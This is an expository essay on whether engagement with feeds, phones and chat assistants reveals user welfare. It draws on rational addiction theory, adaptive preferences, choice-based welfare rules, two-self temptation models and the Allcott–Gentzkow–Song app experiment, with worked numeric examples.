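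Stigler and Becker also suggest a way to tell the two kinds of addiction apart using only behaviour. If people's use grows with exposure, the addiction is probably beneficial when use responds strongly to price and probably harmful when it barely responds. This is because a person with a harmful addiction would increase his dose only if he insisted on the same euphoria even as it became more expensive. If this test worked for feeds, a company could learn about g by changing how easy the feed is to use, for example by adding a delay before each video.

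The heroin test fails in the worked example. With a price of p per unit of use, both users settle at x = 2(1 − p), so a price of 0.1 cuts their use from 2 to 1.8 regardless of g. The test relies on a harm that makes the same enjoyment harder to get, but the harm in the example falls on sleep or friendships. Becker's later work also gives the test little support. In the main model of *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (Becker and Murphy, 1988), how much a lasting price change alters long-run use depends on how strongly past use increases later use, and this effect can be equally strong for good and bad habits. The paper also cites estimates that a 10% rise in the price of cigarettes eventually cuts smoking by about 6%, a response it describes as not small compared with other goods. If viewers needed ever more clips to get the same amusement, Stigler and Becker's warning sign might still be worth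 looking for.

In *Digital addiction*, their 2026 update, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song point out that habit formation alone does not necessarily make people worse off, since it may reflect learning or an investment that benefits them. The persistence they found in 2020 is therefore evidence that S matters, but it does not show whether g is positive or negative.

The example also assumes that the habit doesn't change how much a user wants the product, whatever it does to the rest of her life. But harm could decrease or increase that desire. A viewer who sleeps badly might enjoy the videos less and watch fewer of them, in which case engagement would fall along with his welfare and would be informative after all. In contrast, *Utility Maximization and Melioration* (Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1993) describes a workaholic whose long hours damage his relations with family and friends.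 Time with them becomes less rewarding than work, so he works even more. A feed that crowded out a user's friendships could take up more of her evenings in the same way. Engagement would then be misleading, because it would rise as her welfare fell.

### Users who plan for the habit

The people in Becker and Murphy's model know that using an addictive good now will increase how much of it they use later, and they take this into account. The model therefore challenges the premise that users ignore what a product will do to them. People in it respond to a good's "full price", which is its market price plus the money value of any future harm, or minus the value of any future benefit. A smoker who expects cigarettes to make her ill acts as though each packet cost more than the shop charges, while someone who expects jogging to make her fitter acts as though each run took less effort than it does.

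In the worked example, even a little foresight of this kind brings g back into use. Suppose that the user also counts the effect on next week, and expects to use the product as much next week as she usually does. One more unit of use now adds half a unit to next week's habit, which is worth 0.5 × (0.5x + g) to her. Her use then settles at

x = 4 + 2g

The user with g = 0.5 settles at 5 and the user with g = −1.5 settles at 1, so the company can now tell them apart by their engagement. The user with the bad habit still loses 0.5 a week, because she has counted only one week of its effects. If she counted all future weeks equally, she would never start.

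If a user has complete foresight, her choices are again a good guide to her welfare, since using the product shows that she expects it to be worth its later harms. Stigler and Becker apply this even to heroin, writing that a user who accurately anticipated the consequences would be better off than if somebody had prevented him from taking it.

Critics have objected that Becker and Murphy's theory of rational addiction implies that addicts are happy, when many are plainly miserable. Becker and Murphy reply that people often take up addictive goods after a blow such as a divorce or a lost job, and would be even unhappier without them. If so, heavy use does not show that a person is doing well, even if she plans perfectly. For example, a woman might double her time with a chat assistant after a divorce, when her welfare has fallen even though the assistant is helping. Her use would be evidence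 about how much the assistant contributes to her life, but a poor guide to her overall welfare.

Limited foresight leaves a further difficulty, because the company does not know how appealing the product would be without the habit. For example, the user who looks one week ahead settles at a use of 2 if the first term of her welfare is 0.5x and her habit is harmless (g = 0), but also if the first term is 2x and g is −3. She gains 1 a week in the first case and loses 2 a week in the second. *When Does Static Willingness to Pay Mislead?* (Auer, 2026) examines the same problem for attributes of goods, such as the sugar in breakfast cereal. If eating sugar today changes how much a shopper will enjoy it tomorrow, the amount she will pay for it combines its value now with that of its later effects. Auer finds that data on prices and choices can generally narrow the later part only to a range. This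 matters less if the shopper has weighed everything correctly, because the total is then what we want to know. If she has weighed the later effects at only part of their value, the total is wrong, and we cannot tell from her choices by how much.

Becker and Murphy's model allows users to be short-sighted. People in it can discount the future by any amount, and for someone who discounts it completely, the full price no longer includes the future cost. Becker and Murphy ask whether such a person should be called rational. They also describe a way to tell short-sighted users from those who plan ahead. If people expect the price of an addictive good to rise, planners will cut back now, because using less now makes it easier to use less later, while short-sighted users will wait until the price changes. They list von Weizsäcker's 1971 model among those that assume short-sightedness.

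### Evidence on foresight

Becker and Murphy rest much of their case on smoking. They cite an estimate that, by 1975, the US Surgeon General's first report on smoking in 1964 and other news of the health risks had cut cigarette consumption per person by 34%. Over the same period, smoking fell by more than a third among men aged 21 to 24, although the illnesses were decades away for them. This is strong evidence that many people respond to a distant harm when they are told about it. It gives less support to using consumption as a measure of welfare, because cigarettes did the same damage before the warnings and sales figures did not show it. Similarly, viewers of a feed can respond to its effects on their lives only if they learn what those effects are.

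People can also plan for a good habit. Hussam, Rabbani and colleagues (2022) gave households in rural India soap dispensers with sensors that recorded when people used them, and told some households in advance that the returns to daily handwashing would change. Households that expected future monitoring washed their hands more before it began, as Becker and Murphy's theory predicts.

Laboratory experiments suggest the opposite. Herrnstein and colleagues describe an earlier study in which 17 people earned two cents each time they pressed either of two keys, with ten minutes to earn as much as they could. After each press they had to wait, always two seconds less after the first key than after the second. But the more often someone had pressed the first key in the last ten turns, the longer the wait after either key. The best strategy was to press the second key nearly every time, and nobody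 followed it. All but one pressed the first key more often than the second, and over 40% pressed it at least nine times in ten. Someone who always pressed it would have earned 67% of what the best strategy paid.

These participants had to discover the rule themselves, so they may not have worked it out. In their own experiments, Herrnstein and colleagues told some people how to earn the most, but this only partly helped. People were also more likely to go wrong when a choice affected a longer sequence of later ones. The paper introduces the word "internality" for an effect of a person's behaviour on herself that she ignores or underweights, by analogy with externalities, which fall on other people. In the worked example, gS is an internality. A feed habit that takes months to build should be harder to take into account than a delay that builds over ten key presses.

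A well-known field study of gym attendance cannot be used to determine whether people foresee their habits. In *Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance*, Acland and Levy (2015) paid people to go to the gym and reported that the payments created a habit the gym-goers had not predicted. A later *Comment on “Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance”* shows that this finding rested on incorrectly reported estimates and that the correct ones do not confirm any habit.

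The most relevant evidence comes from the phone experiment, in which Allcott and colleagues told participants about the $2.50 payments three weeks before they began. This allowed them to run the test that Becker and Murphy describe. Someone who planned ahead would have cut back during those three weeks to make the money easier to earn later. The model predicts that people with complete foresight would cut 16.1 minutes a day. In the second half of the period, participants cut about 2 minutes a day, which was 12% of the prediction and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The cut was somewhat larger in the first half, but planning should produce the largest cut just before the payments start.

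When the researchers asked participants to predict their use after the payments ended, the participants correctly expected it to stay lower, and if anything overestimated how long the effect would last. Van den Bijgaart (2018) describes projection bias as difficulty anticipating how one's preferences will change, which keeps people from properly accounting for how current consumption affects their later demand and welfare. The phone users anticipated the change but acted as if they had not. Allcott and colleagues estimate that they gave the habit about 10% of the attention it deserved.

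If the user in the worked example gives next week's effects a tenth of their proper weight, her use settles at about 2.16 when g is 0.5 and about 1.95 when g is −1.5. Engagement is then slightly informative, because the user who benefits uses the product a little more. But ordinary differences in how much people like videos would easily hide a gap of 10%.

The phone result calls for caution because it shows only that people did not plan for the effect of their habit on later use, not that they ignored its effect on their lives. Someone could fail to cut back ahead of a payment for using her phone less and still avoid a feed because she expects it to ruin her sleep. The participants were also volunteers, recruited through Facebook and Instagram adverts in spring 2020, and Allcott and colleagues note in their update that short video has since become far more popular. The contrast with the Indian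 households may also be real, since washing hands before a meal is fairly deliberate, while a phone user makes dozens of small decisions a day that hardly feel like decisions. Researchers could run the same test on a chat assistant by announcing a future payment for using it less and checking whether people cut back before it starts.

The argument thus depends mainly on the premise that users give little weight to how a product is changing them. The conclusion still holds if the habit is treated as a skill, and users' mistakes about the current week only make engagement a worse guide to welfare. The argument can fail if users foresee the product's effects on them and take those effects into account, which they may do to varying degrees. A deliberate purchase with well-known consequences may reveal a good deal about welfare. The case against engagement is stronger for a product that people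 pick up many times a day without knowing its long-run effects.

### What use still reveals

Even when users in the worked example ignore the habit completely, their use still shows what this week's use is worth to someone who already has the habit. This value is x²/2, or 2 once use has settled, and it is the same for both users. Skipping a week would lower that week's welfare from 3 to 1 for the user who benefits from the product, and from −1 to −3 for the user it harms. The harmed user has a good reason to open the app today, although she would be better off if she had never started.

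Real prices give some idea of this value. Participants offered $2.50 an hour to reduce their use gave up 39% of it, so Allcott and colleagues infer that they valued that part at less than $2.50 an hour. This figure reflects participants' existing habits and would be the same however those habits affected their sleep or friendships. Surveys, payments for giving up access and periods of abstention can improve on engagement as a measure of welfare only to the extent that they capture these effects.

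## Ranking outcomes when tastes change

If a woman who loved travel films comes to prefer cooking videos and now watches little else, her evenings are worse judged by her old tastes but better judged by her new ones. Von Weizsäcker (2013), in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, compares this problem to measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the table. He suspects that economists assumed fixed tastes for so long because they saw no other way to judge an economy by what its members want. But a rod can still be useful if we know how its length changes, so he looks for a pattern of taste change under which "better off" still has meaning.

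### Improvement one step at a time

In the simplest version of his theory, a person's tastes this month depend only on what she consumed last month. An improvement sequence is a series of options in which she prefers each option to the previous one, judging by the tastes the previous one gave her. For example, she prefers B to A by the tastes she formed on A, then C to B by the tastes she formed on B. She never has to compare C with A, and she might have refused C if offered it at the start.

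Von Weizsäcker needs one assumption about value to treat such a sequence as progress. His Improvement Axiom is that people would rather move along an improvement sequence than stay where they are, even knowing that their tastes will change on the way. He considers this assumption weak, and it is the only point at which his theory compares lives lived under different tastes.

The axiom would make little sense if an improvement sequence could end where it began. Von Weizsäcker (2017), in *The Normative Co-evolution of the Market Economy and Democracy*, illustrates the worry with Hans in Luck, the Grimms' character who starts with a lump of gold and is happy with every swap until he has nothing. If somebody then gave him another lump of gold, he would be back where he started and could repeat the same swaps.

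Von Weizsäcker calls a person's preferences adaptive if, whenever she has A and would prefer B, she would still prefer B to A after switching and getting used to B. For example, someone with adaptive preferences who lives in Berlin and would rather live in Paris will still prefer Paris once she has settled there. Fixed tastes always meet this condition.

With two options, and leaving ties aside, there are only four cases:

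| Tastes formed on travel films favour | Tastes formed on cooking videos favour | Adaptive in von Weizsäcker's sense? | Improvement sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | Travel | Yes | Cooking → travel |
| Cooking | Cooking | Yes | Travel → cooking |
| Travel | Cooking | Yes | None |
| Cooking | Travel | No | Travel → cooking → travel → … |

A cycle requires the viewer to want cooking videos when she is used to travel films, and travel films when she is used to cooking videos. The condition rules this out because it requires that if she wanted to switch to cooking videos, she still prefers them after switching. *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* (von Weizsäcker, 2005) calls the tastes in the last row "anti-adaptive". A viewer who quickly tires of whatever she has been watching would have such tastes.

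In von Weizsäcker's theory, outcomes can be compared because people's tastes drift towards what they already have. The drift makes a person less willing to change, so any change she accepts must be attractive enough to overcome her attachment to what she has. If she kept wanting what she lacked, a recommender could more easily lead her through a series of changes that she accepts but that return her to where she started. This result is surprising because the drift looks like a reason to distrust people's choices, as with Elster's fox, who stops wanting the grapes he cannot reach.

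### From two options to many

With three options, the condition is no longer enough to rank them. Von Weizsäcker gives an example, restated here with videos. A viewer used to cooking ranks travel first, then cooking, then comedy. Once used to travel, she ranks comedy first, then travel, then cooking. Once used to comedy, she ranks cooking first, then comedy, then travel. Each switch still looks right to her after she has made it, so her preferences are adaptive in von Weizsäcker's sense. Yet she goes from cooking to travel to comedy and back to cooking.

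To exclude such cases, he considers options that vary in amount, such as hours of each kind of video, and adds further conditions:

- A small change in the amounts or in her tastes does not reverse a clear preference.
- More of everything is always better.
- If two sets of tastes differ, the indifference curves they give through any one basket of goods meet only at that basket. (An indifference curve joins baskets that a person values equally.)
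- With more than two goods, if she can improve her way from one basket to another through a third, she can also do so through some mixture of the first and last.

Under these conditions, he proves that preferences that are adaptive in his sense never allow a circular improvement sequence. The proof is long, but he gives a short argument for the case in which we can put a number U on how well off a person is. Suppose each basket is worth most to someone whose tastes have formed on it. Then, for every step from A to B,

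U(A, tastes from A) < U(B, tastes from A) ≤ U(B, tastes from B)

The first inequality holds because she wanted to move, and the second because getting used to B can only make it better for her. The number rises with every step, so she cannot return to where she started. Someone who grew tired of B, however, could lose everything she had gained by moving.

A second theorem shows when outcomes can be ranked even though a person's tastes change. Suppose that there are no circular improvement sequences, that the first two conditions above hold, and that what she eventually buys on a given budget does not depend on her initial tastes. Then there is a fixed function V such that V(y) is greater than V(x) exactly when an improvement sequence leads from x to y. V ranks outcomes as an ordinary utility function would. It also accounts for her long-run purchases, so an economist could in principle estimate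 it from what people buy once their tastes have settled.

An invented example shows how V can rank two baskets when neither the old nor the new tastes would settle the matter. A viewer gets c hours of cooking videos and t hours of travel films a month, and values them at

c^w × t^(1−w)

The weight w depends on last month's viewing, according to w/(1 − w) = √(c/t). The more cooking she watched last month, the more she cares about it now.

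| Tastes formed on | Value of 9 h cooking, 1 h travel | Value of 7 h cooking, 2.5 h travel | Value of 5 h cooking, 5 h travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 h cooking, 1 h travel | 5.20 | 5.41 | 5.00 |
| 7 h cooking, 2.5 h travel | 3.96 | 4.76 | 5.00 |
| 5 h cooking, 5 h travel | 3.00 | 4.18 | 5.00 |

Scores can be compared only within a row. A viewer used to nine hours of cooking and one of travel would refuse an even split, which scores 5.00 against 5.20 for her current mix, and a viewer used to the even split would refuse to switch to nine and one. But the first viewer would accept seven hours of cooking and two and a half of travel, and once she was used to that, she would accept the even split. No improvement sequence leads from the even split back to nine and one. In this example V is √c + √t, which rises from 4 to 4.23 to 4.47 over these steps. The even split is therefore better in von Weizsäcker's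 sense, although she would have refused it at the start.

### When the product chooses the steps

V shows which outcomes a person could reach by steps she would welcome, but not whether she took such steps. A step counts only if she preferred the new basket to the old one. If the feed stopped showing travel films before she switched to cooking videos, her viewing log cannot establish that she preferred the cooking videos.

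An improvement sequence can still do harm if people ignore side effects, as the man in the earlier habit example ignored his lost sleep. The theorems guarantee only that the sequence won't lead people back to where they started.

The assumption about starting tastes is also doubtful for a feed. Von Weizsäcker considers the case where the same budget can lead people to different resting points, depending on where they begin. A person may settle at a point with a lower V because every small change within her budget looks worse to her. An improvement sequence leads to the better point, but its early steps exceed her budget. For a viewer, the budget might be her free evenings. She might need a two-week holiday, with time to read as well as watch, to rediscover books, and without it she stays with the clips.

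Whoever influences her starting tastes can therefore determine where she ends up. Von Weizsäcker's example is advertising that shifts a customer's starting tastes so that she ends up at the worse point instead of the better one. He suggests that this could make advertising illegitimate and justify government intervention, and he applies the idea to cigarettes. The same test would apply to a feed that chooses a new user's first hundred videos, but it requires knowing where she would otherwise have settled. A company that showed every new user the same kind of videos at first would have no record of where users settle after a different start.

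Von Weizsäcker is more relaxed about products that people reject at first and later embrace. He argues that a market economy benefits from "preference entrepreneurs", who launch things that most people would have voted against and expect tastes to catch up, and he cites Steve Jobs's strategy at Apple. The argument is appealing because majorities might otherwise block a great deal that they would come to value. But if tastes are adaptive in his sense, people often approve of whatever they have. He makes this point himself about health care, where the British, the Germans and the Swiss each strongly prefer their own system, although he suspects that two of the three countries could do better. Users who protest against a redesigned feed and then grow attached to it might have grown just as attached to a different redesign.

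Von Weizsäcker adds that when other people influence a person's tastes, the resulting preferences can serve as a standard of her welfare only if those influences compete with one another. On a feed, thousands of video makers compete for attention under a single ranking system. If that system favours tastes that are easy to satisfy, competition between the video makers will not correct it. A user who divides her evening between three apps and a book club comes closer to meeting his condition.

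### A rule that never overrules a choice

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, rank outcomes without a theory of how tastes change. They propose that option x is better for a person than option y if she never chooses y when x is available. When her choices conflict, the rule leaves them unranked.

The rule cannot produce a cycle. Suppose that a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, and a person is offered all three. She has to choose one, and whichever she chooses is beaten by another. But by definition, she never chooses an option when one that beats it is available. This argument requires knowing what she would choose from all three, which choices between pairs do not show. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that any other rule that ranks more options sometimes implies that a person could have done better than an option she chose.

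The rule cannot rank two outcomes if a person's preference between them has reversed. Clara, an invented user, sang in a choir before she joined a video feed. At that time she preferred a choir evening to an evening of clips, and preferred clips without adverts to clips with them. Two years later she prefers either kind of clips to the choir, and still dislikes adverts. The rule ranks clips without adverts above clips with them, but it cannot rank either kind against the choir. It can therefore help a company choose between two versions of its feed, but it does not show whether Clara is better off for having joined.

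Measuring the outcomes in money does not resolve this. If a user would once have given up a month's access for $2 but now wants $50, the rule implies that a month is worth between $2 and $50 to her. If a subscription costs $10 a month, the rule can't determine whether she is better off paying for it.

All this assumes that Clara faces the same options before and after. Bernheim and Rangel distinguish between circumstances of choosing, such as the time at which someone decides, and circumstances that affect the experience itself, such as hunger. To tell them apart, they suggest asking whether the circumstance would change if somebody else made the decision. Clara would still have her taste for clips if her sister planned her evening, so by this test the taste resembles hunger. "Clips for someone who loves them" and "clips for someone who doesn't" are then different options, so her choices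 don't conflict, as they would if her taste were a circumstance of choosing. But her choices also don't help answer our question, since she never chose between having the taste and not having it.

### What Bernheim changed

In 2008, Bernheim and Rangel held that choices deserve respect because they are choices, whatever lies behind them. By 2016, Bernheim deferred instead to the judgement behind a choice, so he excluded choices like Norma's, which rested on a mistake about the boxes. He therefore first decides which choices to admit as evidence, then applies the 2008 rule to those that remain.

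He excludes a choice as a mistake if the person misunderstood her options or their consequences, given the information available to her, and she chooses differently when she understands them. Regret alone is not enough, because relying on it would arbitrarily favour the later view over the earlier one. Clara might say "I wish I'd stayed in the choir" because she has changed her mind again. She would be describing a mistake if she said "I forgot that rehearsals and the late-night clips would clash, or I'd have chosen differently".

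This revision helps when users are confused, but it helps less when nobody knows what the product does over several years, because there is no information for users to misread. If Clara understood everything on both occasions, both choices still count and the rule gives no answer. Bernheim accepts this, and proves that his rule is the only one that avoids cycles, respects every consistent choice and never overrules a choice admitted in the first step. Anyone who wants a more definite answer therefore has to find grounds for excluding more choices.

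The range of uncertainty is sometimes small enough to accept. Bernheim describes a study of default contributions to American workplace pensions, in which workers behaved as if changing the default were extremely costly. Analysts disagree about whether to treat this apparent cost as real, but the answer made little difference to which default was best, since only workers who opt out bear the cost, and for them it was much lower on average. Changed tastes are harder to deal with when they reverse the comparison we care about, as in Clara's case.

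### One user, several standards

Clara's case is harder if we suppose she would have refused to join the feed had she seen in advance how she would be living now. She watches clips most evenings and has left the choir, and she is glad of the change. She finds the clips restful and remembers the choir as hard work. Is she better off?

Judged by her earlier tastes, Clara is worse off. The advantage of using them is that the feed had no part in shaping them, so the company cannot improve its results by changing the standard. But they are hard to defend as her true tastes. Von Weizsäcker raises this objection to the traditional view that persuasive advertising is wasteful, asking why the preferences people had before they saw an advert should be the right ones. If we always judged by earlier tastes, we would also have to count learning to love opera as a change for the worse, and something presumably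 shaped Clara's taste for choirs too. Someone could reply that we need the earlier tastes only as an independent check. That is a reason to distrust the company's use of her later approval, but it doesn't show that she has lost anything.

Her later tastes support the opposite verdict, and they belong to the person who has to live this life. She has also tried both ways of spending an evening, whereas the earlier Clara had tried only one. But she might have been equally glad of whatever she ended up doing, and had she stayed in the choir, she might now be pleased that she never joined the feed. If she would have approved of either outcome, her approval does not show which was better. People do not come to approve of everything, however. Von Weizsäcker mentions customers who regret what they bought from door-to-door sellers, which is one reason a legislator might give them a right to return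 it. A user's approval of a product is therefore more informative when more of its other users come to regret it.

Informed reflection seems to offer a way between the two. We could ask what Clara would choose if she understood both lives. Bernheim gives an example about retirement saving. A man would save nothing if left alone, but 10% of his income after seeing adverts with happy pensioners on cruise ships. After an adviser explains the consequences without recommending anything, he chooses 8%, and would prefer 10% to nothing. That preference gives a reason to run the adverts that doesn't depend on anyone else's view of how much he should save.

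An adviser could likewise show Clara how her sleep, friendships and singing had changed. But the Clara of two years ago and the Clara of today might give different answers even if both understood every fact. The earlier Clara may also be unable to grasp how restful the clips feel without acquiring the taste for them, and then she would no longer be the earlier Clara. It might help to ask which tastes she would like to have, since she may enjoy clips and wish that she didn't. Some economists propose ranking preferences this way. Von Weizsäcker objects that this only assumes fixed tastes again, one level up. Clara's wishes about her own tastes could change too. Reflection is still valuable because it removes disagreements that rest on ignorance, though a real difference in what the two Claras care about remains.

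If the two Claras disagree, perhaps both their views should count. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew treats someone whose values will change rather like a group whose members disagree. He proposes that she decide by a weighted average of what her past, present and future selves value. Suppose the earlier Clara rates the choir life 8 out of 10 and the clip life 3. After taking up clips, she rates the clip life 7. If she had stayed in the choir, she would have grown a little tired of it and rated that life 6. With equal weights on the earlier and later selves, the choir life scores 7 and the clip life 5. The clip life scores higher only if the later selves get more than five-sixths of the weight.

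This approach gives an answer where Bernheim and Rangel's rule gives none, but it requires information that their rule doesn't. Somebody has to choose the weights, and the selves must use the scale in the same way, so that a 7 from today's Clara means what it would have meant two years ago. We might defend such comparisons by pointing out that people make them all the time, for instance when a parent decides which of two children minds more about losing a turn. These comparisons are rough but can be good enough when the difference is large. The weights don't matter when all the selves agree. For example, a man who would once have refused to scroll until two in the morning, and who hates doing it now, is worse off under any weighting.

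A harder objection is that a product can create the selves whose ratings are averaged. A feed that made its users easy to please would raise their later ratings, and so raise the average. We could give less weight to a self that a company has shaped for its own benefit, but then we would have to judge how the user's tastes came about, which the average was supposed to make unnecessary.

Measuring welfare by experienced happiness avoids having to choose between Clara's earlier and later tastes. If her evenings contain more pleasure and less distress than they otherwise would, a hedonist would conclude that she is better off in that respect, whatever she preferred before or prefers now. Measuring happiness could also reveal a habit that had made her want clips more while enjoying them less. The usual philosophical objection is that a pleasant life can lack things that matter, such as friends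 or the exercise of a skill. A hedonist can reply that losing them matters when it makes a life feel worse, and that otherwise the objection assumes hedonism is false.

Happiness ratings also have practical difficulties. Bernheim points out that people who have had a colostomy report being about as happy as everyone else, yet are often willing to pay large sums to reverse it. He thinks they have probably adjusted what the numbers mean to them. In pilot surveys he ran with a colleague, very few people rated their present happiness below 4 on a seven-point scale, although low ratings of past happiness were common. If Clara rated her choir years at 3 and the present at 5, part of the gap could come from a reluctance to admit being unhappy now. Comparing her with similar people who never joined the feed would remove that bias, but not the effect of any change in how feed users interpret the scale.

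Finally, we could look at how Clara acquired the taste. If she gave up on the choir because the feed had taken up her evenings and she could not face catching up on the music, her gladness may be resignation of the kind Elster describes. If she spent months comparing the two while both were open to her, it looks more like a discovery. But a taste can start badly and still lead to a good outcome. A friend might have tricked her into her first rehearsal, and singing could still have been the best thing in her life. Nearly everyone also gets their tastes from parents, schools and neighbours they did not choose.

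The origin of a taste is therefore more useful for deciding how far to trust the other standards than as a standard itself. Clara's approval counts for little if the same process would have made her approve of anything profitable to the company. It counts for more if she kept seeing her choir friends, could leave the feed easily and had rejected other things it recommended. A company can check some of this by giving randomly chosen users a different ranking system for several months, then offering both groups both systems and seeing whether each group prefers the one it is used to. If each does, their approval mostly reflects what they are used to. If both groups prefer the same system, the company has much better evidence that users like it for some other reason.

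## Engagement metrics on feeds

A feed can take up more of someone's evening than he thinks it should, even if his tastes never change. A man might plan every evening, year after year, to watch half an hour of clips but keep watching until midnight. His problem is temptation, which leads people to act in the moment against a judgement they hold before and afterwards. If his tastes had adapted instead, he would now plan to watch until midnight and be content with that. Watch time rises in both cases, but his plan changes only if his tastes do, so under temptation we can still use the plan to learn what he wants.

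### A model with two selves

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models temptation on a feed. It compares the company running the feed to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping somebody would move the bowl. The company in the model wants only to make its users happy, so anything that goes wrong comes from misreading their behaviour, not from a wish to sell adverts.

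Each user has a reflective self and an impulsive self. A visit to the feed goes like this:

1. The reflective self opens the app if she expects to gain from the visit as a whole, including any part of it that she won't control.
2. While she is interested, each video is worth v to her on average and takes up time that would be worth W elsewhere. After each one, she stays interested with probability q, so this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) videos on average.
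3. Once she has had enough, further videos are worth nothing to her. But each video appeals to her impulsive self with probability p, and when it does, she goes straight on to the next. This phase adds p/(1 − p) videos on average, and each costs her W.

Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content and q its span. Adding up the two phases gives

engagement = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

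welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Moreishness therefore raises engagement and lowers welfare, while a longer span raises both as long as the videos are worth her time. The table shows an invented example where v = 1.5, W = 1 and a company tries two changes to its feed.

| Version of the feed | q | p | Videos per visit | Welfare per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
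| More moreish | 0.90 | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| Longer span | 0.923 | 0.5 | 14 | 5.5 |

In the original version, the user watches ten videos that each raise her welfare by 0.5 and one that lowers it by 1. Both changes add three videos to the average visit, so they would score the same in a test that compared session lengths. But of the added videos, she wanted only those from the second change.

If the company keeps raising p, visits reach 15 videos when p is 5/6, and she then gains nothing. Beyond that point she stops opening the app. The company sees engagement climb steadily and then drop to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness varies, the version with the highest engagement gives the user no benefit. They suggest that this may be why some of a platform's heaviest users announce that they are deleting their accounts.

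A more moreish video may also be a better one. Suppose q stays at 0.9 and the value of a video rises with its moreishness, so that v = 1.5 + 0.4p. Raising p from 0 to 0.5 then increases engagement from 10 videos to 11 and welfare from 5 to 6. Raising p to 0.8 increases engagement to 14 but reduces welfare to 4.2. A company that correctly found that engagement and welfare rose together after the first change would be wrong to rely on engagement to judge the second.

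### When engagement and welfare come apart

Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that if the most engaging content a company could offer is not the best for the user, it must either be more moreish than the best content or have a longer span but be worth less per item.

Higher engagement can also leave a user worse off when temptation plays no part. Suppose someone wants to fix a dripping tap, and each video she watches takes time worth 1 to her. After subtracting that time, two good videos worth 3 each would give her a welfare of 4, while a padded series of ten worth 1.3 each would give her 3. She makes no mistake by watching the padded series, because each video is worth slightly more than the time it takes. The series produces five times the engagement but leaves her worse off, even though her tastes are fixed and she has full self-control.

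Engagement is a good guide when neither possibility arises, which requires that no content is very moreish and that all of it has about the same value. If p never exceeds a, and every value lies within b of some typical value v₀, then a company that maximises engagement costs the user at most

2b × (length of the best session) + a(v₀ + b)/(1 − a)

With a = 0.05, b = 0.01, v₀ = 1.5 and a best session of ten videos, she loses at most 0.28 from a welfare of about 5. A library of lectures of similar quality might come close to these conditions, but a feed that mixes friends' news with celebrity gossip probably doesn't.

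A company cannot observe p, q or v, but some usage data reveal more than others. In the model, the reflective self decides whether to open the app, so the number of visits gives information that their length does not. If sessions get longer while fewer people visit, the content has probably become more moreish. A company can also suggest a break in the feed. People who are still interested will carry on, and people who were watching on impulse will tend to leave.

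Visits are informative only if users decide to make them. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that someone who follows a clip shared by a friend on another site hasn't made that decision. Neither has a commuter who opens his feed at the bus stop out of habit, before thinking about what he wants to watch. The model leaves out such habits because it assumes that users have fixed tastes, and Kleinberg and colleagues leave habit formation to future work. Their results therefore add a second reason to doubt engagement metrics but don't cover adaptation.

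The model also treats the reflective self's preferences as the person's actual ones. That seems right for the man who regrets every late night. It is less obviously right for someone who enjoys her clips, regrets only the late hour, and plans shorter evenings mainly because she thinks she ought to. If a person chooses half an hour in advance but two hours in the moment, Bernheim and Rangel's rule would rank neither choice above the other.

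### Can users train the feed?

Defenders of engagement ranking could say that users can teach the system by skipping what they dislike. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) works out how far ahead a user has to look for this to be worthwhile.

One of his examples is a woman who plays music while she works. She wants calm music, but she is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her and keep her listening for longer. Her reflective self decides whether to start what the app offers, and her impulsive self determines how long she goes on. The app recommends the music predicted to produce the most listening. Suppose she listens to the singer for 20 minutes at a time and to calm music for 10. She would have to refuse the singer more than half the time before calm music produced more listening and the recommendations changed.

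Refusing has a cost, because the singer's songs are worth something to her. Say that a round of calm music is worth 10 and a round of the singer 8. If she refuses the singer now, she loses 8, and then gains 2 on every later round in which the app offers calm music instead. She comes out ahead only if she looks more than five rounds ahead, counting the present one. In general, her horizon has to exceed

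value of calm music / (value of calm music − value of the singer)

If the singer were worth 9.5, the user would need to look more than 20 rounds ahead. So users are least likely to get away from content that is only slightly worse than what they want. They lose little each time, but the losses add up throughout the session, whereas a user who looks far enough ahead loses only once.

This threshold applies when other listeners' behaviour pushes the app towards the singer. If enough people share her wish for calm music, she needs less foresight. A "not interested" button can also help, even if it is a nuisance to press. If each press lowers her utility by 1, the horizon in the example falls from 5 rounds to 3.5, because she can send a clear signal while still listening to the singer some of the time.

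Shirali assumes that users know what each kind of content is worth to them, that the system knows how each type of user behaves, and that interests stay fixed during a session. His result therefore concerns temptation, but adaptation could make the problem worse. If hearing the singer every day raised the value of her songs from 8 to 9.5, the horizon would rise from 5 rounds to 20. If their value rose above 10, the listener would no longer want to train the app.

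### Measuring habit and temptation separately

The phone experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song is the most direct attempt to measure habit and temptation separately. They paid people to use six apps less, and use stayed lower after the payments stopped, which showed that it was habit-forming. To measure temptation, they gave a randomly chosen 60% of participants a tool for setting daily time limits on their apps, with any change to a limit taking effect only the next day. Someone who expects to give in to temptation may want such a tool, which is of no use to a person who always does what she planned.

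About 89% of people who got the tool set limits tight enough to have reduced their earlier use, and 78% still had such limits more than three weeks after the last survey, although nobody paid them to. Over twelve weeks, the tool cut use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. On average, people were willing to give up $4.20 to keep it for three weeks.

Allcott and colleagues combined the results of the two treatments to estimate temptation in dollars. In the first three weeks, the limits cut use by about 24 minutes a day. A payment of $2.50 for each hour of reduced use had cut it by 56 minutes a day, so a charge of about $1.09 per hour of use would have had the same effect as the limits. Temptation therefore increased use by as much as paying people about $1.09 an hour to use the apps would have.

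Habit then adds to the effect of temptation. An extra minute of use per day over three weeks leads to about a third of a minute more per day over the next three weeks, which in turn raises later use. In their model, the 24 minutes grow to 48 in the long run. The table shows the daily use implied by their estimates.

| Modelled use of the six apps | With temptation | Without temptation |
|---|---|---|
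| With habit formation | 153 minutes | 105 minutes |
| Without habit formation | 78 minutes | 54 minutes |

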